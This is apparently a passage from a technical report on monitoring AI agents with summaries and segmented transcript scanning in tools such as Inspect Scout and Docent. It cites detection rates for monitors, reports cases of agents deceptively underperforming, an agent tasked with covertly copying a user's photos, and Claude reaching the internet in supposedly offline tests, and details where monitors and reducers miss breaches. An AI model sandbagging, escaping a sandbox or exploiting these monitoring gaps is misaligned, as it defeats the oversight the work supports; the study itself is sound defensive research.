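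Claude 4 Sonnet, serving as both the agent and its step-by-step monitor, detected 40 of the 52 tasks (76.9%). The monitor could read the task instruction and the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Summarizing improved detection by up to 13%, or about five to seven more tasks, depending on whether the figure is relative or in percentage points. The gain was larger for Claude 4 Sonnet than for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Tian and colleagues still consider this kind of monitoring unreliable.

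One of their examples suggests why an overview helps. An agent was told to secretly copy a user's pictures so that someone could steal them later. A monitor given only the commands took this for an ordinary file copy and raised no alarm. When it was also given the instruction and the agent's reasoning, it recognized the theft.

Every task was malicious, so these detection rates raise the same doubt as recall on Mohammadi's support desk. Tian and colleagues had harmless versions of the tasks, which they used to study refusals, but did not report how often the monitors flagged them. Summarizing could therefore have raised detection partly by making the monitors flag more readily in general. Most runs also took only 8 to 10 steps, so the experiment does not test a report on hundreds of interactions.

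### Later uses of summaries

By August 2025 Anthropic had extended the method to potentially harmful cyber activity. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives automated influence operations as an example of misuse that may be visible only in aggregate. Each post in such an operation can be an ordinary political opinion, and the violation is that one account produces thousands of them.

The company also uses summaries to monitor its own staff's coding agents, but there the classifier runs before the summarizer. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes a supervisor model that checks at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. The supervisor reads the latest action together with the earlier ones and raises about 10,000 flags a week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filters out common false alarms, then summarizes the remaining transcripts recursively. A researcher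 reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

This arrangement saves much reading, but the researcher learns of an attack only if every stage passes it on. The supervisor detected 91% of 187 simulated attacks. Anthropic did not test the filter in the same way and gives no figures for the summaries. If the filter and the summaries each kept 95% of the real cases, the researcher would learn of about 82%. The 20 transcripts offer little protection against this loss. Suppose 2,000 transcripts remain after filtering and ten of them show the same serious problem. If the researcher picks 20 at random, the selection will include at least one of the ten in only about one week out of ten.

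Omissions can also bias counts made from summaries. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They produced a summary of each account's activity, extracted the attack techniques from the summaries, and counted 13,873 actions. The counts can include only what is in the summaries. If summaries tend to leave out brief or routine steps, those techniques will look rarer than they are, and studying more accounts will not correct the error.

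If a rare event leaves a recognizable trace, investigators can search the original text for it instead of relying on summaries. In September 2026, Anthropic searched its models' transcripts for cases like four known incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found all four incidents again, and no others as serious. This kind of search would not find a click farm, which leaves no such trace in any single transcript.

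## Inspect Scout and Docent: how transcript-reading tools combine results

Existing software provides most of the parts of a two-stage judge. Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built with Meridian Labs, runs scanners over transcripts. A scanner is a function that reads all or part of a transcript and returns a result, such as whether the agent refused its task. Meridian Labs publishes the documentation, and UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* introduces Scout. METR, which evaluates AI models, runs Scout on transcripts from its own evaluations, and its *Running Scout Scans* lists scanners for cheating, deliberate underperformance and broken test environments.

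### Automatic segments in Scout

Meridian Labs (2026) added automatic splitting to Scout in version 0.4.20, released on March 16. If a transcript doesn't fit in the scanning model's context window, Scout cuts it into segments of at most 80% of the window. It sends every segment to the model with the same prompt, and a reducer combines the results. The changelog up to version 0.4.31, from May, lists no later change to the reducers.

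Whether Scout splits a transcript therefore depends on the scanning model's context window. A model with a million-token window reads the 120,000-token office run in one call. Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* describes a setting that overrides the window size. With this set to 25,000 tokens, Scout would cut the office run into about six segments of up to 20,000 tokens each. Scout otherwise splits only transcripts that don't fit in the window, so a designer who wants shorter texts because the model judges long ones badly has to change this setting.

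The default prompt, printed in Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, introduces the text as a transcript, then gives the question and an instruction to write an explanation that cites messages by number. Scout uses the same wording when the text is only a segment of a transcript. The model can tell that it has a segment only from the message numbers, which continue from one segment to the next, so a segment might begin at message 61.

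This could cause false alarms. One of METR's example configurations has the model check whether the agent gave up before finishing the task. Every segment except the last stops in the middle of the work, so a model that treats such a segment as the whole run could flag the agent as having given up.

A designer can replace the prompt with one that explains that the transcript has been split into segments. Scout also accepts a function that writes the question from the full transcript, and this function could copy the user's opening rules into the prompt for every segment. Rules in the system message need special care because Scout leaves out system messages by default.

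Scout can also scan each sub-agent's conversation separately, but its reducers work only within one conversation. If the user gives the main agent a rule about emails and a sub-agent sends an email, Scout returns one result for each agent and does not combine them.

### The office run under each default

Scout's default reducer depends on the type of answer the designer asks for. Suppose Scout cuts the office run into its six windows, each prompt includes the user's opening rules, and the scanning model gives the answers in the table.

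| Answer type | Default reducer | Question | Answers for segments 1 to 6 | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Any: yes if at least one answer is yes | Did the agent email a client without approval? | no, no, no, no, yes, no | yes |
| Number | Mean | How many euros did the agent spend? | 0, 190, 0, 180, 0, 210 | 96.67 |
| One label | Majority | Was the agent compliant, or did it commit a minor or serious breach? | compliant four times, serious breach, compliant | compliant |
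| Several labels | Union | Which problems occurred? | none, none, wrong amount, none, unapproved email, none | wrong amount, unapproved email |
| Structured fields | Last | Was there an unapproved email, and how much did the agent pay? | six pairs, ending with "no, €210" | no, €210 |
| Free text | A model | Did the agent follow the user's rules? | six short texts | depends on the texts |

The mean gives the wrong answer even though all six numbers are right. The agent spent €580, over the €500 limit, but the mean is about €97. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* also lists reducers for the median, the most common value, the maximum and the minimum, but none for the sum. A designer who wants a total has to write a custom reducer, a short function that takes the list of results and returns a single result.

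Under majority, a transcript with five compliant segments and one containing a breach is labeled compliant. Ties go to the last segment, so a transcript with two segments always gets the second one's label.

The default reducer for structured answers discards the most, although these answers seem best suited to a two-stage judge because they can hold rules, actions and amounts in separate fields. The reducer merges some auxiliary fields but returns only the last segment's value, so the result omits the breach in segment 5 and the first two payments.

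The union keeps both problems, but it also keeps the wrong ledger amount that the agent corrected in segment 6. It removes duplicates too, so three unapproved emails would look the same as one.

The yes-or-no default gives the right verdict here. But like the any-failure rule for traces, it lets one false alarm decide the result.

Each default suits some questions. A mean is reasonable for efficiency ratings, a majority for something that stays the same throughout a run (such as the language the agent writes in), and the last result for how the run ended. But only free text gets a final judge by default, so a designer who picks another answer type because it is easy to tabulate may get an unsuitable reducer with it.

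Sometimes none of the segment answers is right for the whole transcript. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) built a Scout scanner for refusals in cybersecurity tests, with four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal. A refusal is partial if the agent shows some refusal but still makes meaningful progress, and critical if it keeps refusing and never attempts the task. The paper generally recommends splitting long transcripts, but this scanner uses whole transcripts because a model may refuse at first and comply later.

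Suppose Scout splits such a run anyway, and the agent refuses throughout segments 1 and 2 but works on the task in the other four. Two segments are then labeled "critical refusal" and four "no refusal", so a majority vote returns "no refusal". The right label is "partial refusal", which a rule that only picks from the six answers can't return. A final judge could work it out from the order of the notes.

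### Chunked reading without a final judge

A small experiment with a fixed rule gives some support for letting a single segment decide. It used 553 agent transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens from METR's MALT dataset. Of these, 293 were benign, and in the other 260 the agent deceptively underperformed. In all but 17 of the 260, it did so because researchers had told it to behave in a certain way, and the experimenters removed the message with those instructions before the test.

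GPT-4.1 mini, which has a million-token context window, rated each transcript for deception from 0 to 100, once with the full transcript and once in chunks of 20 consecutive messages. The highest chunk score became the transcript's score, and the threshold for detection was 50. No second model read the chunk outputs, so the experiment tested splitting without a final judge.

In three of the six categories of underperformance, reading in chunks caught about 93%, 86% and 45% of the transcripts that the full reading had missed, and in a fourth it helped only slightly. The full reading did better on only one transcript. Both methods missed all 70 transcripts in the remaining two categories, so each detected at most 73% of the deceptive runs and judged at most 87% of the 553 transcripts correctly.

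All of the errors from chunked reading were missed detections. It raised no false alarms on the 293 benign transcripts, so its false-alarm rate per transcript is probably below about 1%. At the 3% per window assumed earlier, taking the highest score would have produced many false alarms, so this model's rate per window was much lower. A final judge would have had no false alarms to dismiss and could have helped only by finding deception that the model missed in every chunk. In the two failed categories, the scores were close to zero, so a judge who saw only the scores would have had no evidence of deception.

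The experimenters suspect that chunks helped most where the evidence was concentrated in one stretch of the transcript, but they didn't measure this. If they are right, the result doesn't carry over to cases where a rule appears in one window and its breach in another. They also tested only one chunk size and one small model, and reading in chunks used more calls than reading the full transcript.

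### What the model reducer receives

For free-text answers, Scout puts each segment's answer, value and explanation into one prompt and asks a model to combine them into one result. The prompt contains no messages from the transcript, so this model is a final judge in the strict sense. The designer can choose a different model for this step and write the instructions that precede the segment results.

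In its sample instructions for combining security findings, Meridian Labs asks the model to put the most severe issues first, merge overlapping findings and keep the summary short. This works for a list of problems but could lead to a wrong verdict. The model might leave out a permission that excuses an action, because a permission is not a problem, and it might merge three similar payments into one finding. For the office run, the instructions should have the model list every rule and permission, check each action against the permissions that came before it, and add up the payments.

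The default prompt asks for an explanation with every answer type, so a final judge has something to read even when the answers are yes or no. A designer can pass these results to the model reducer instead of the default reducer. But an explanation written to justify "no" may contain no more than the verdict notes on the office run did. A free-text question that asks for rules, actions and amounts would give the final judge more information.

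### Docent's reading steps and what they can cite

In Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, a coding agent writes an analysis plan for the user, and the plan determines how to combine results. There is no fixed table of reducers. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes two kinds of executable step. A query step selects, filters or groups data, and in a reading step, a language model evaluates what a query returned.

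Transluce's *Reading Steps* lists the possible inputs, which include whole transcripts, slices of transcripts and the results of earlier reading steps. A plan for a two-stage judge therefore needs four steps:

- a query that cuts each transcript into slices
- a reading step that writes a note on each slice
- a query that groups the notes by transcript
- a reading step that gives a verdict on each group

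The plan also sets the fields of each note. If the plan enables citations for a text field, the model must link what it writes there to passages in its input. Messages in a slice keep their numbers from the full transcript, so if a note on the fifth slice cites message 212, a reader can find that message directly.

Transluce warns that a step can cite only the items that the plan passes directly into it, not the items that earlier steps cited. If the final step receives six notes, its verdict can cite the note on slice 5 but not the email that note cites.

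A person can still open that note and follow its citation, much as Anthropic's reviewers open the interactions that a report cites, but the final judge cannot. If the agent only saved the email to client B as a draft, the window judge might still write in the note that the agent sent it. The verdict would cite the right note, and the note would cite the right message. Because no later step compares the claim with the message, the verdict would be wrong even though it looked well supported.

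The designer can repair the chain by putting more into the notes, or by passing the cited messages along with them.

| What the final step receives | What its verdict can point to | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent emailed client B." | The note | A person opens the note and follows its citation |
| The same claim with "message 212" | The note, and the message number as plain text | A person goes directly to the message |
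| The claim, the number and a quotation | The note and the quoted words | The final judge compares the claim with the quotation, and a program checks that message 212 contains it |
| The note and message 212 itself | The message | The final judge reads the original text |

If a note includes a quotation, the final judge could notice that the words "saved to drafts" do not support the claim. But the window judge chooses the quotation and may leave those words out, so the last option, fetching the cited messages, is safer. Each note would need a number field for the message's position. The second query should then be able to fetch the messages, because queries can use earlier reading results and compute where a slice begins and ends.

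One of Transluce's examples takes the message containing an error and the three messages on either side, seven in all. If the notes cite ten messages in different places and a message averages 300 tokens, passing on a seven-message slice for each citation adds 21,000 tokens. Passing on only the cited messages adds 3,000, but neither option helps if no note cites the rule.

Scout's message numbers serve the same purpose. They continue across segments, so "M212" refers to the same message in every note. If each segment started again at 1, "M12" could refer to a different message in each note. Scout turns the numbers in a model's explanation into references to the original messages. A custom scanner still has access to the full transcript when it combines results, so it can look up the cited messages and add them to the final judge's prompt. A working reference shows only that the message exists,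 so someone still has to check that the message supports the claim.

### Testing a scanner against human labels

Meridian Labs' *Validation* explains how to compare a scanner with human judgments. The user reads some transcripts and records each one's identifier and correct answer in a file. Scout then shows the percentage of answers that match and marks the result for each transcript. A match can mean an equal value or, for example, a number at least as high as the expected one. Meridian Labs' *Results* describes labels for dividing the cases into groups such as development and test, so the user can improve a prompt on some cases and measure it on others.

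Dubois and colleagues recommend choosing validation cases from every category of answer, including borderline cases. If a scanner reports only detections, people should also read transcripts it did not flag. Questions of judgment, such as whether an output is harmful, need several raters, who ideally do not know the scanner's answer. The user should repeat the validation after changing the scanning model.

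A file with one answer per transcript tests the whole scanner, but it doesn't test how the reducer combines results if every transcript fits in one segment. A scanner can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose its model misses every real breach but raises a false alarm on 3% of the other segments, independently. On transcripts with 40 segments and one breach, the yes-or-no default would still return "yes" about 70% of the time. Recording in the file which messages contain the evidence would expose this, because the scanner's references would point to different messages.

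Scans that return several results per transcript have a similar weakness. If the expected value for a label is true, validation passes with one positive result, even if the results for two other sub-agents are negative. If the expected value is false, every result with that label must be negative or missing. In both cases the check is applied to the separate results, so it does not test a combined verdict.

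To test the combining step separately, a label set needs:

- transcripts with at least two segments, cut at fixed places
- the right answer for each segment, from annotators who have read only that segment
- the right answer for the whole transcript, from annotators who have read all of it
- the numbers of the messages that decide the answer
- cases in which the facts are spread out, such as a late approval, a repaired error or payments that exceed a limit only in total

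Scout cuts a transcript at points that depend on the scanning model's context window, so changing the model can move the cuts, and the segment labels then no longer match the segments. To prevent this, the designer should set the window size by hand. Segment annotators must not see the rest of the transcript, because a window judge doesn't see it either.

Scout can store such labels. Meridian Labs' *Custom Scanners* describes loaders, which are functions that pass chosen groups of messages to a scanner. A validation case can also list several message identifiers, so a designer can validate the segment answers with one file and the overall verdicts with another.

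The reducer can then run without the window judges, because it needs only a list of results. A designer can write these by hand from the segment labels, with an explanation for each result. Suppose the full scanner is right on 26 of 40 long transcripts, and the reducer is right on 34 when it receives the hand-written results. Better window judges could help the scanner get at most about eight more transcripts right, if their notes keep the same format.

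The other six errors come from the reducer or the note format. To tell these apart, a person reads the same hand-written results without the transcripts and gives a verdict on each run. If the person gets two of the six right, the results for those two contained enough information and the reducer was at fault. In the other four, the notes probably lack the deciding fact, so the designer should change the note format before trying a stronger final judge.
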